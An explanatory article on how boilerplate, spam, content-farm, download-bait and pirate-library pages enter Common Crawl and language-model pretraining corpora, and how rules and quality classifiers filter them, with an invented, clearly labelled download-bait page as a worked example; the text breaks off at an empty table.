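# How boilerplate, spam and piracy pages in web crawls affect language models

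## What are these pages, and how do they reach a language model?

A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the public web. Along with encyclopedias, newspapers and forum threads, the web holds cookie notices that repeat on every page of a site, pages that exist only to attract visitors from search engines, and pages that falsely promise free copies of books. Developers filter out many of these notices and pages before training, but not all of them.

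### Training on text

A model reads and writes in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Developers train it on a corpus, a body of text that they have selected and cleaned. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training program repeatedly adjusts it so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. The text has no labels to distinguish physics from advertising. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, notes that there is too much text for people to label or review by hand, so selection has to be automated.

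Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If it is given the first line of a spam page, it will probably write the rest of a spam page. In later stages, called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Web text enters in bulk during pretraining, so any influence a junk page has mostly begins there.

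### Common Crawl

Few organisations can copy billions of web pages themselves, so many of the others start from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Gil Elbaz, who had sold an advertising company to Google, founded it in 2007 because he worried that Google's store of data would give it a monopoly on innovation. Common Crawl says that its archive now exceeds 10 petabytes, that it has about 18 staff, and that most of its money comes from the Elbaz family's foundation. It releases a new crawl roughly every month, and reported 2.16 billion pages in the one for October 2026.

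In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack examined 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. Baack adds that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, and that leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their pretraining data. Outsiders therefore learn about junk in training text mainly from open corpora, most of which derive from Common Crawl.

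The crawler cannot follow every link. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by the organisation's crawl engineer, counts more than 25 billion distinct addresses among the links in an average month's 3 billion pages. Since 2017 Common Crawl has chosen among them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. For a domain *x* the score is

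H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x),

where the sum runs over every other domain *y*, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that leads from *y* to *x*. A domain that links directly to *x* adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to *x* adds nothing. A higher score gives a domain a better chance of entering the crawl, and a larger allowance of pages once it is in. In 2022, according to Nagel, the limit was 35 million addresses for a top domain and 1,000 for one in the long tail.

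The crawler also favours addresses that it has never fetched or has not fetched for some time. It returns less and less often to pages that do not change (Common Crawl, 2026). The August 2026 crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, and about a third of the addresses were new to the archive (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

When Common Crawl (2017) released its first map of links between sites, it presented harmonic centrality as a ranking less influenced by spam. If a spammer sets up 300,000 domains that all link to one site, those links add at most 300,000 to the site's score. By comparison, in a web of 120 million domains, about the size of Common Crawl's map in the summer of 2026, a site that half of them can reach in four steps scores at least 15 million. But if that site gives the spammer a single ordinary link, the same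 60 million domains can reach the spammer's site in five steps, so it scores at least 12 million. A rank also applies to a whole domain, which should help anyone who opens a spam blog on a big free platform. In the 2021 data that Nagel shows, blogspot.com ranked 24th and had more than 5 million subdomains.

In its early years Common Crawl did not try to remove spam. It explained that people who want to build a spam filter need a crawl with spam in it, and that it had no resources to check a filter's mistakes. In October 2017 the crawler fetched 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from a cluster of spam sites on 70,000 domains. Nagel reports that their links led to 320,000 domains with 2.5 billion subdomains, close to the number of pages in a typical crawl. *November 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced Common Crawl's first active measures against link spam. The organisation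 now limits how many subdomains it fetches from any domain and blocks the worst clusters, and its staff step in when the crawler gets stuck.

The 2017 cluster suggests why a larger crawl takes in more spam. A script can generate subdomains and pages without end, while a newspaper has a finite number of articles, so a crawler that keeps going collects more and more of the script's output. Common Crawl's director instead told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would bring in "more junk" because it would reach lower-ranked pages.

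Rank is a rather poor guide to quality, though. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from Common Crawl itself, Ostendorff (2026) scored 3 million pages from a 2024 crawl with ten quality classifiers, small models that rate a page's worth as training text. When only a tenth of the pages could be collected, choosing sites in order of centrality yielded between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing them at random. Choosing with full knowledge of each site's quality would have yielded 4 to 8 times as many. If anything, the sites that Common Crawl had covered least thoroughly were better. Ostendorff measured classifier scores, not spam, and only on sites already in the crawl, so the study does not refute the director, but it does mean that lower-ranked sites are not necessarily junk.

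Machine-written text is more common on domains that fewer sites link to. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that 27.5% of text pages on the least-linked domains contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked. Many of those pages belong to small businesses and clubs, and a page can be machine-written without being spam.

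### Four kinds of page

The words "junk" and "spam" get used for at least four different things, with different makers and very different text.

Boilerplate is text that repeats across the pages of a site, such as menus, cookie notices and footers. Site owners and the makers of their publishing software add it to help visitors find their way or for legal reasons, and it earns no money by itself. Good pages contain it too. A fine essay on beekeeping has the same forty words of navigation as every other page on its site, so it makes sense to remove the boilerplate and keep the essay.

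A spam page is made to attract search traffic or links and offers readers little or nothing. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues (2007), who built automatic detectors for web spam, defined it as the use of deceptive techniques to get a page an undeservedly high score in search engines. Some spam pages carry advertisements or try to sell something, while others only link to further pages to raise their rank. A content farm is a site or network that publishes such pages cheaply and in large numbers, and earns money from the advertisements beside them. Farms used to pay people a little for each article, and many now use language models. The articles can be grammatical and even correct, so it is hard to distinguish a content farm from ordinary marketing.

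A download-bait page is a spam page built around the title of a real book, film or program that its maker claims to offer free, often without having a copy. The maker runs a script that inserts each title from a long list into the same template. People who search for a free copy land on the page, and its button takes them to something that earns the maker money, typically an advertisement, a survey, a "free trial" that asks for card details, or an installer for unwanted software.

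The page below, the novel and its author are all invented. In this example, the novel came out in 2011 and is 240 pages long.

> **A Winter at Carrow Mill PDF Free Download | Helen Dastrup**
>
> Home | Books | New Releases | Top 100 | Contact
>
> Download A Winter at Carrow Mill by Helen Dastrup, free PDF, EPUB and MOBI. A Winter at Carrow Mill is one of the most popular books by Helen Dastrup. The book was published in 2019 and has 312 pages. If you are looking for A Winter at Carrow Mill free PDF, you have come to the right place!
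>
> DOWNLOAD NOW | READ ONLINE
>
> Tags: a winter at carrow mill pdf, a winter at carrow mill free pdf, helen dastrup epub, helen dastrup books free download, carrow mill read online no sign up
>
> Reviews: ★★★★★ "Amazing book, I could not put it down!" (John S.) ★★★★★ "Fast download, works great on my phone." (Maria)
>
> © All rights reserved

The same page could be used for any other book by changing the title and the author's name. The year and page count are wrong because nobody checked them. The page contains nothing about the novel's plot.

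A pirate library, by contrast, hosts real copies of copyrighted works without permission. The people who run these sites are usually anonymous. Some believe books should be free, and some make money from donations, paid memberships or advertisements. The text is the publisher's own, edited and proofread, apart from occasional scanning errors. A model trained on a pirated file of *A Winter at Carrow Mill* would learn from the same sentences as a model trained on a licensed copy. The dispute is over permission and payment, which a filter for bad writing doesn't address.

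Pirated books also tend to reach a corpus separately from web crawls. Common Crawl collects almost entirely HTML, the code of web pages, and rarely PDFs or other files, partly to stay within US fair use doctrine. Its crawler would therefore collect mainly the catalogue of a pirate library, and a developer who wanted the books would have to download them separately. Download-bait pages are HTML, so the crawler can archive them in full.

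### From crawl to corpus

Developers do not train on the raw archive. Their procedures differ in detail and in order, but most include these stages:

- **Text extraction:** a program takes the readable text out of each page's HTML and tries to leave the boilerplate behind.
- **Language identification:** a program guesses the language of each page, and developers keep the languages they want.
- **Rules:** simple tests, such as a minimum length or a list of banned words, throw out pages or single lines.
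- **Deduplication:** a program removes copies and near-copies of text.
- **Quality classifier:** a small model scores each page, and developers keep the high scorers.
- **Mixing:** developers combine the remaining web text with chosen sources, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books, and decide how much of each to use.

How much boilerplate remains depends partly on the format a developer starts from. Common Crawl publishes a plain-text version of every crawl, and Nagel points out that it keeps navigation, headers and footers. A developer who works from the HTML can remove them. On the invented page, good extraction would remove the menu and the copyright line but leave the sales pitch, because that is the main text.

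So a page can be in the archive and never reach a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from a site running Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Two crawls from 2025 contained 36 of these pages, but a search of the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb, a large open corpus, had taken from the same crawls found only one. The paper's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had let through 3.0% of maze pages, which predicts about one page out of 36. These results cover a single site, and maze text is stranger than most spam, so a download-bait page in passable English might be more or less likely to pass the filters.

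### How the text could matter

Pages that get through filtering could waste training computation. A token from a page advertising a "free PDF" takes as much computation to train on as a token from a chemistry textbook, and a developer who can train on only a fixed number of tokens has to leave out better text to make room for it.

A language model could also learn to imitate these pages. Pretraining teaches it to predict whatever is in the corpus, and its own writing might then pick up anything from a habit of using certain stock phrases to the whole form of a sales page, including made-up reviews.

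These pages could also teach the model false things. The invented page gives the wrong date (2019) and the wrong length (312 pages) for *A Winter at Carrow Mill*. If the same script feeds a thousand sites, both errors appear a thousand times, and an obscure novel may have only a handful of accurate pages to counter them. A filter that deals with one of these problems can miss another. For example, a classifier that favours fluent prose will pass a fluent page with the wrong date.

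## How much of a web crawl is spam, boilerplate or piracy?

The harm these pages could do depends partly on how common they are. Published figures range from about 2% to 25%, but they are compatible because the researchers counted different things.

Researchers define spam differently. Becchetti and colleagues applied the term only to pages that use deception to rank higher in search results. Other researchers include short advertisements that deceive nobody. A content farm's correct but pointless article on removing wine stains might or might not count as spam.

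The unit of measurement matters at least as much. Suppose a crawl covers 80 ordinary sites, each with 1,000 pages of 1,000 tokens, and 20 spam sites, each with 50 pages of 200 tokens. Spam makes up 20% of the sites, 1.2% of the pages and 0.25% of the tokens. If the spammers use scripts to expand each of their sites to 20,000 pages, spam is still 20% of the sites, but it is now 83% of the pages and half of the tokens. A model trains on tokens, so the share of tokens matters most here.

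The share probably also varies with language, so a figure for English may be wrong for Finnish. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties. They applied one of the models to FineWeb-2, a corpus in which text in every language is cleaned by the same process. Among German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish, the largest differences were in commercial bias (how much the aim of selling something slants the text) and information density (how much of the text is content rather than repetition). Idahl and colleagues think these differences come from the web itself rather than from the cleaning.

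Researchers usually count spam, boilerplate and pirated pages in text that is already cleaned, so the raw crawl may look quite different from their figures.

### Spam in a cleaned English corpus

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a large English corpus with WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each page a topic and one of 24 formats. A page's format describes its style, intent and venue; examples include academic writing and user reviews. The researchers took candidate classes from web directories and the most common sites, tested them with a language model, and merged some that the model did not reliably distinguish.

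One of the 24 categories is "Spam / Ads", for pages that are mainly "spam content, SEO keyword stuffing, or short online ads" or that seem to serve no purpose. (SEO is search-engine optimisation, and keyword stuffing means cramming a page with phrases that people search for.) The category includes some pages that most people would not call spam, such as an honest two-line advertisement. It probably leaves out many content-farm articles, because they have a subject, proper paragraphs and an apparent purpose.

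To label a page, the team gave its text and web address to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and asked which format fit best. Running this model on the whole corpus would have cost far too much, so they trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate it. They trained the classifier first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 labelled by the large one, and used it to label the rest of the corpus.

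On test pages where the large Llama model was at least 75% confident, the small classifier chose the same format 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. These figures exclude the 21% of pages on which Llama was less confident. They also measure agreement with Llama, which can be wrong. Small errors matter a lot for a rare class. If the classifier mistook one ordinary page in a hundred for spam, spam's estimated share would rise by about a percentage point.

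The classifier put 2.2% of the corpus's 200 billion tokens, or about 4.4 billion, in "Spam / Ads". That is nearly as much as academic writing (2.7%) and almost three times as much as question-and-answer forums (0.8%). Wettig and colleagues trained one of their models on 29 billion tokens drawn at random from this corpus, about 640 million of which were spam by this measure.

The 2.2% is a poor guide to the raw crawl, because the team started with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and removed 88% of them with rules and deduplication before running the classifier. Spam made up only 0.3% of the raw tokens if this cleaning removed no spam, and 88% if it removed nothing but spam. The true share must lie somewhere between, but it can't be narrowed down from these numbers. The spam cluster that Common Crawl's crawler ran into in October 2017 gives a minimum for one month, since it alone accounted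 for 1.5% of that month's pages. Selecting the best documents with a quality classifier lowered the 2.2% to 0.5% or 1.4%, depending on the quality classifier.

Several other formats could hold pages that someone made for search traffic:

| Format | Share of tokens | What could be hiding in it |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | Shops with copied descriptions, some download-bait pages |
| Content listing | 7.9% | Pages of links and snippets with nothing behind them |
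| Listicle | 3.1% | "Ten best" lists that earn a commission on each sale |
| User review | 1.9% | Invented reviews |
| Truncated | 0.9% | Pages that promise a text or video and don't show it |

Product pages, content listings and listicles together make up 22.5% of the tokens, ten times as much as the spam class. Most are presumably ordinary shop pages, site indexes and magazine lists, but the format labels don't distinguish these from junk. Content farm pages written in the first person might also be labeled as personal blogs, the largest format at 22.9%.

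The classifier is also not given a page's links, and WebOrganizer's instructions state that the model must infer them from the text. This makes link spam harder to detect, since a page that exists only to raise another site's rank may contain normal prose.

A language model would probably classify about 2.2% of the text in a cleaned English corpus as spam. The share that people wrote to attract search traffic is likely larger, perhaps several times larger.

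### Other labelled corpora

In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) applied WebOrganizer's formats, including "Spam / Ads", to a much bigger corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. They published the labels, so anyone can count the spam documents with a short query. If spam took up 2.2% of the tokens here too, that would be about 530 billion tokens. This estimate is rough because the two teams cleaned their text differently.

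Essential-Web was also heavily cleaned, keeping 9.5% of the 248.4 billion documents taken from 101 crawls. Deduplication removed the most, including many documents that appeared in more than one crawl. A count of spam in the raw crawls depends on whether a page fetched in ten different months is counted once or ten times.

The corpus also has a "Machine-Generated" label, which covers garbled text and "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. A fluent article written by a language model would not normally get this label.

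People don't agree very well on labels like these. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents by format, subject, depth of reasoning and education level. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is how often two labellers agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For pairs of people who labelled the same documents, kappa averaged between 0.38 and 0.54. Two language models reached 0.81 with each other, and every person agreed better with the models than with the other people.

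The team therefore used language models as the reference. That seems sensible for consistency, but models may also agree because they share the same mistakes. The averages cover four labels, so they don't show how well people agree on spam alone, though people probably disagree about whether some pushy product pages are spam.

Idahl and colleagues avoid having to draw a line between marketing and spam by grading commercial bias on a five-step scale, up to pure marketing. They applied it to 10,000 documents from each tier of Nemotron-CC, an English corpus that its makers had sorted into five tiers by quality. Even the top tier included documents with heavy commercial bias or nothing but marketing. Counting all marketing as spam would give a much higher total from these labels than counting only deception. One weakness is that Idahl and colleagues tested the labels against the judgements of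 another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, rather than those of people.

### Machine-written sites

The largest figures in this area are for the amount of machine-written text, which is an imperfect measure of spam even though content farms now rely on language models.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) searched for sites whose informative prose is written mostly by a language model, with little human input. They randomly sampled about 1.3 million of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January 2020 and July 2026.

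Programs that detect machine-written text make too many mistakes on single pages. He and Govindan give an example of what that would do. Suppose 5% of sites are machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of every 100 sites it would flag the 5 machine-written ones and about one more, so roughly a sixth of its accusations would be false. They therefore judge a site on many pages at once:

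1. A program extracts the main text of each sampled page. It drops pages with fewer than 200 tokens, pages that are not in English or not prose, and pages that share more than half their text with other pages on the site.
2. An open-source detector called Binoculars scores each remaining page. A low score means that a language model probably wrote it.
3. If a site has 15 usable pages, the program summarises their scores as nine numbers: the 10th percentile, the 20th, and so on up to the 90th.
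4. A simple classifier turns the nine numbers into a verdict on the site.

To train and test the classifier, the team needed sites of known origin. They took 10,000 that Common Crawl had archived in October 2014, before language models could write usable web pages. They also copied 1,172 of these sites and had a language model rewrite the main text of each copy from a short description. The method wrongly flagged 0.12% of the 2014 sites as AI-generated. One of them was an online Bible, probably because the detector had memorized the text, which made it as predictable as machine-written text. The method missed 1.5% of the rewritten copies and between 2% and 3% of sites the team made with commercial AI site builders.

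Those error rates hold only for older models. After Wix, one of the site builders, overhauled its software in September 2026, the method missed all 67 new sites that the team made with Wix. It also missed every test site made by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram, a commercial detector, identified the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan kept Binoculars and present their results as lower limits.

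He and Govindan dated each site by its earliest archived page in their sample. Among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then dipped, and was 20.9% for early 2026. The dip may not be real, because they suspect that the detector misses text from newer models, and the last figure is based on only 2,839 sites. Across the whole sample, which includes many older sites, the share was 7.3%.

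The 20.9% is a share of new sites, and each site counts once however much text it has, so the machine-written share of a crawl's text could be different. Only 9% of the sampled sites had 15 usable pages, so the figures leave out small sites and those that consist mainly of lists, pictures or very short pages. The method also doesn't count sites that are only partly machine-written, which seem to be common. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14.0% had clearly more machine-like scores afterwards. When the team shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% met the same test.

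A small number of sites can hold a large number of pages. He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that shared a single advertising account. Each covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, under the name of an invented author with a generated portrait. These 18 sites make up less than 0.2% of the machine-written sites that the team found, but together they have more than 290,000 posts.

Those 18 sites look like a content farm. Many of the other machine-written sites belong to plumbers, clinics and other small businesses, whose owners presumably didn't want to write the text themselves. About 80% of machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, but so did 60% of the rest. Some machine-written sites do fit the strict definition of spam. One set of 32 sites with the same design and code carries no advertisements. These sites publish bland articles on jewellery, science and similar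 topics, and exist to link to customers of a Russian network that sells links to raise search rankings. A classifier that reads only text would not see those links.

Visokay and colleagues estimated 11.6% to 27.5% of pages using a much looser test, which would count even an article written by a person if a machine had polished its introduction. The two sets of figures therefore measure different things, even though they look similar.

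Neither study is a good substitute for a count of spam, partly because spammers filled sites with generated pages long before ChatGPT. At most, they suggest that spam counts from a few years ago are out of date. The new content farms produce fluent text, which is harder to recognise as spam than a list of keywords.

### Boilerplate

Boilerplate is hard to count because most of it appears within ordinary pages. WebOrganizer classifies whole pages by format, so it counts a cookie notice at the top of a newspaper article as news. Its closest format to boilerplate is legal notices, which covers pages of terms and privacy policies and accounts for 0.6% of tokens.

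The proportion of a page that is boilerplate depends heavily on the page's length. A 40-word menu is 4% of a 1,000-word page but 40% of a 100-word page. A crawl with many short pages will therefore contain proportionally more boilerplate, even if every site has the same menu. Rules that drop short pages will reduce that proportion, even though they leave the menus on the remaining pages.

He and Govindan's filters provide a rough measure of boilerplate. Before looking for machine-written text, they extracted each page's likely main text with a program, removed short pages and pages that were not prose, and then discarded any page with more than half of its text repeated elsewhere on the same site. Even after the earlier steps, nearly a quarter of the remaining pages in the recent sample failed the repetition test, which cut the pages still in use from 27.1% of the total to 20.7%. On sites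 found through Bing searches, about 11% failed.

The result suggests that this extractor leaves a good deal of repeated text behind, but it isn't an exact measure of boilerplate. Some of those pages will be full copies of an article at a second address, and a page with 40% repeated text isn't counted. The team also sampled at most 640 pages from a site, so they missed any repetition outside the sample.

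Essential-Web has a label for the same problem. One of its categories flags errors in extraction, including headers, footers and menus that a program took for content. Unfortunately, this is the least reliable category in the set. In one comparison, the model that labelled the corpus agreed with the reference models on 79% of documents, which sounds good until one learns that chance would have produced 71%. That gives

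κ = (0.79 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.27.

The same model's kappa for formats was 0.88. So the "Spam / Ads" labels in Essential-Web are more reliable than the labels for leftover menus, and a count of boilerplate based on the menu labels could be far off.

Part of the difficulty may be that the boundary between content and boilerplate is unclear. A list of related articles is useless in the middle of an essay, but on an index page it is the content. A model given only the extracted text has to infer which kind of page it came from. Idahl and colleagues instead grade the ratio of content to navigation on a five-point scale, which at least distinguishes an article with one stray menu from a page that is almost all menu.

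### Piracy and download bait

A program can't determine from a page's text whether the site had permission to publish it, so researchers have to start from a list of sites to count piracy. WebOrganizer, for example, would classify a chapter of a pirated novel as creative writing, a format that makes up 1.9% of tokens and also includes licensed fiction, poems and song lyrics. It would put a pirated textbook in a different category.

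The Washington Post's *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart* (2023) ranked the sites in C4, a corpus that Google made from Common Crawl in 2019, by how many tokens each supplied. The pirate library b-ok.org ranked 190th. The article also found at least 27 other sites that the US government had named as markets for pirated or counterfeit goods.

Twenty-eight sites are a tiny share of the about 15 million in the corpus, but a site ranked 190th supplied far more text than almost any other. Common Crawl collects web pages and very few book files, so much of that text was probably the library's catalogue of titles, authors and descriptions. If so, the rank is evidence that C4's makers did not keep pirate sites out, but not that the corpus held many pirated books. The count is also a minimum, because the government names only the most notorious markets, though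 some of those sell counterfeit goods such as handbags.

It also does not cover pages that falsely promise a book, which are usually on obscure sites that no government has listed. Neither WebOrganizer nor Essential-Web has a class for these pages, and one like the invented page for *A Winter at Carrow Mill* has no obvious place in either. Its tags are keyword stuffing, which points to "Spam / Ads". But it also describes and promotes a product, like a product page, and the text it offers is missing, which might make it "Truncated". The classifier could put two copies of the same template in different classes if one has a longer description of its book.

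The published labels could still provide a first estimate. Essential-Web labels documents that refer to something they don't contain, with phrases such as "Download here". Legitimate pages would get this label too, such as a council page that links to a parking form, so a researcher could select only the labelled documents that are about literature and also count as "Spam / Ads". The researcher would then have to read a few hundred of them to see how many are bait, and a similar sample of product pages to see how many bait pages the search had missed.

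## What do rules and quality classifiers do with a spam page?

Few of the filters that developers apply to Common Crawl target spam specifically, so a spam page can pass or fail for reasons largely unrelated to whether it is spam.

The invented download-bait page for *A Winter at Carrow Mill* is a good test case. Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released with the training data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the steps that turned Common Crawl into the models' corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains in more detail the similar steps used to make FineWeb.

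### The page meets the rules

Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls and extracted the text from the HTML, as FineWeb's makers did. FineWeb's makers found that small models trained on the extracted text scored higher on benchmarks than small models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made plain text.

Once the menu and the copyright line are gone, about 120 words of the Carrow Mill page remain: the heading, the sales pitch, two buttons, the tags and the reviews.

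The next step drops every page whose address is on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, though FineWeb's list covers only adult sites. This is the only rule that doesn't use the page's text, so a spam page passes if its domain is too new to be on the list.

The next rules concern length and characters. A common minimum is 50 words, which the page meets. Other rules remove pages with too many symbols or too few letters. Many pipelines take these rules from MassiveText, the corpus DeepMind built for its Gopher model. One such rule requires most words on a page to contain a letter, and about 95% of the words on the Carrow Mill page do. The exceptions are the rows of stars, the upright bars and two numbers.

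Another Gopher rule checks for stop words, the short, common words found in most English sentences. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes the rule as requiring at least two occurrences of words from the list "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". A bare list of search phrases would often fail, but the Carrow Mill page passes because its sales pitch contains eight such words.

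The page is close to the limit set by the repetition rules, which restrict how much of a page can be repeated lines, paragraphs or short phrases. In the MassiveText version, a page fails if its most common four-word phrase takes up more than 16% of the characters. "Winter at Carrow Mill" appears four times with capitals, which is about 13% of the page. Two more lower-case uses among the tags bring the total to about 19%. The page therefore passes if the program treats capital and lower-case letters as different, but fails otherwise. Another 25 words about the book would bring it under the limit either way.

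A stricter limit would catch the spam page. Penedo and colleagues tried a limit of 7.9% for four-word phrases, along with similar limits for shorter phrases. They did not adopt these limits, which removed 56.7% of the tokens in their test.

Olmo 3's developers also remove pages that contain common spam phrases. A list that included "free download" would catch the Carrow Mill page, but it would also catch a legitimate page that offers a free download of a tax form. For scientific PDFs, which they crawled separately, the developers instead dropped any document in which spam and search-engine keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words. One such keyword would put a 120-word page over that limit.

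Some pipelines delete individual lines and keep the rest of the page. The rules for RefinedWeb, an English corpus from 2023, delete short lines with phrases such as "items in cart". If a developer added "download now" to that list, the rule would delete the two buttons and leave the sales pitch. The page would then look more like an ordinary book description.

This page should easily pass the language test, in which a small classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. Olmo 3's developers then apply rules from another corpus, MADLAD-400, to individual sentences. The four sentences of the sales pitch are ordinary English and would probably pass, though the line of tags might not.

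FineWeb has three further rules of its own, all about lines:

- At most 12% of the lines end with punctuation: the page fails. This rule removed 10.1% of tokens in a test on one crawl.
- At least 10% of the characters are in duplicated lines: the page fails. This removed 12.5%.
- At least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters: the page fails. This removed 3.7%.

The Carrow Mill page has no duplicated lines and few short ones. If the extraction program puts all the tags on one line and both reviews on another, the page has five lines. Only the sales pitch ends with punctuation, so the share of lines that do is 20% and the page passes. If the program gives each button, tag and review its own line, the page has eleven lines, the share falls to 9%, and the page fails.

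Penedo and colleagues derived these rules by comparing a better and a worse version of a 2013 crawl, not by studying spam. They compared the two on more than 50 statistics, looked for values that were more common in the worse version, and turned those into 16 candidate rules. They then trained small models on the filtered text and chose the three rules that raised benchmark scores most. The worse version contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, so the rules probably remove some spam, but only spam that can be recognized by its layout.

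FineWeb also uses rules from Google's C4 corpus. One C4 rule deletes every line that does not end with punctuation. On the Carrow Mill page, that would leave only the sales pitch, which might then be too short to keep. FineWeb left this rule out because it removed about 30% of all tokens. It kept the C4 rules that delete lines about cookies and terms of use, which removed less than 0.5%. That figure is presumably low because the extraction program had already removed most of this boilerplate.

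A well-made download-bait page could therefore pass every rule. The example page might fail on repetition or on its line endings, but its maker could fix both by adding a few sentences to the template.

### Why a removal rate is not a spam rate

In Olmo 3's pipeline, the rules removed 84.6% of documents, leaving 38.8 billion. The rules remove pages for many reasons besides being junk, so this percentage doesn't measure how much of the web is junk.

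Mohri and colleagues applied each of several filters separately to the whole of a random sample of about 670 million tokens, drawn from a pool of Common Crawl text collected before 2023. Two rows of the table describe complete sets of filters. One is the RefinedWeb rules, and the other is the set used to build DCLM-Baseline, a corpus from an open research project called DCLM. The DCLM-Baseline set adds deduplication and a quality classifier to the RefinedWeb rules.

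| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition limits | 45.3% |
| At least two English stop words | 50.4% |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% |

The English filter removes more than any other single rule in the table, but it doesn't measure quality, so it discards a Finnish newspaper along with Finnish spam. The stop-word rule probably also removes mainly text in other languages, but it is much looser, because a page can pass with two stray English words in a menu. At least 22% of all tokens pass the stop-word rule and fail the English filter, since 50.4% pass the first and only 28.2% pass the second.

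The RefinedWeb rules include the English filter, which keeps 28.2% of the text. All the rules together keep 13%, so the other rules remove a little over half of the English text. They remove spam, but also shop listings, tables, song lyrics with a chorus, and pages with only a few words.

The step from 13% to 2.1% removes five-sixths of what is left. Part of this is deduplication, which discards the second copy of an article whether the article is good or bad. The quality classifier then ranks pages, and the developers choose how many to keep. If they keep the top tenth, they discard the rest, however good those pages are.

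None of these figures can therefore be used as a count of spam. They also can't show how much spam each filter catches, because that requires labels on the pages before and after filtering. Wettig and colleagues have such labels for the last stage, the quality classifier.

### Two quality classifiers

FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates a language model's opinion of how educational a page is. Penedo and colleagues built it in three steps:

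1. They asked Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren.
2. They ran each page through a smaller model that turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. They fitted a formula that predicts Llama's rating from those numbers.

The formula is a weighted sum,

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b,

where the *e*'s are the numbers in the page's embedding, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from fitting the formula to 410,000 of the rated pages. The program rounds the score to a whole number, and pages with 3 or more stay. That leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

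On the remaining 50,000 rated pages, the classifier's decisions had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of kept pages that Llama had given a 3 with the share of pages with a 3 that the classifier kept. So the classifier makes a fair number of mistakes even if we treat Llama's ratings as correct.

Under its instructions, Llama scores each page by adding up points. A page gets one point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also carries advertisements. To reach three, it needs a coherent introduction to something in the school curriculum. The Carrow Mill page might get one point for naming a novel and its author, or none, and would be removed either way. The instructions don't include checking facts, so a coherent article on volcanoes could get three points even with the wrong date for Krakatoa.

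The DCLM classifier instead scores how closely a page resembles a set of reference texts. Wettig and colleagues describe the set as mostly conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The rest comes from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier is built with fastText, a simple program that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It learns which words and pairs are more common in the reference texts than in ordinary web pages, and scores new pages accordingly.

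Olmo 3's developers trained a classifier of the same type, with two more collections of chatbot conversations in the reference set, but they use its scores differently. They sort pages by topic, then divide each topic into 20 tiers by score. In one example they give, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times.

The Carrow Mill page would therefore compete only with other pages about books. If it scored badly, it would be left out of the training data, but a spam page that scored very well could appear there several times.

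The topics come from WebOrganizer, which also has a "Spam / Ads" format. Ettinger and colleagues say they sorted pages by topic, not by format, so they did not use the spam label.

### What the classifiers do to the spam share

Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to their cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens. For each classifier, they kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens and counted the formats again.

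| Format | Before | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier | After DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
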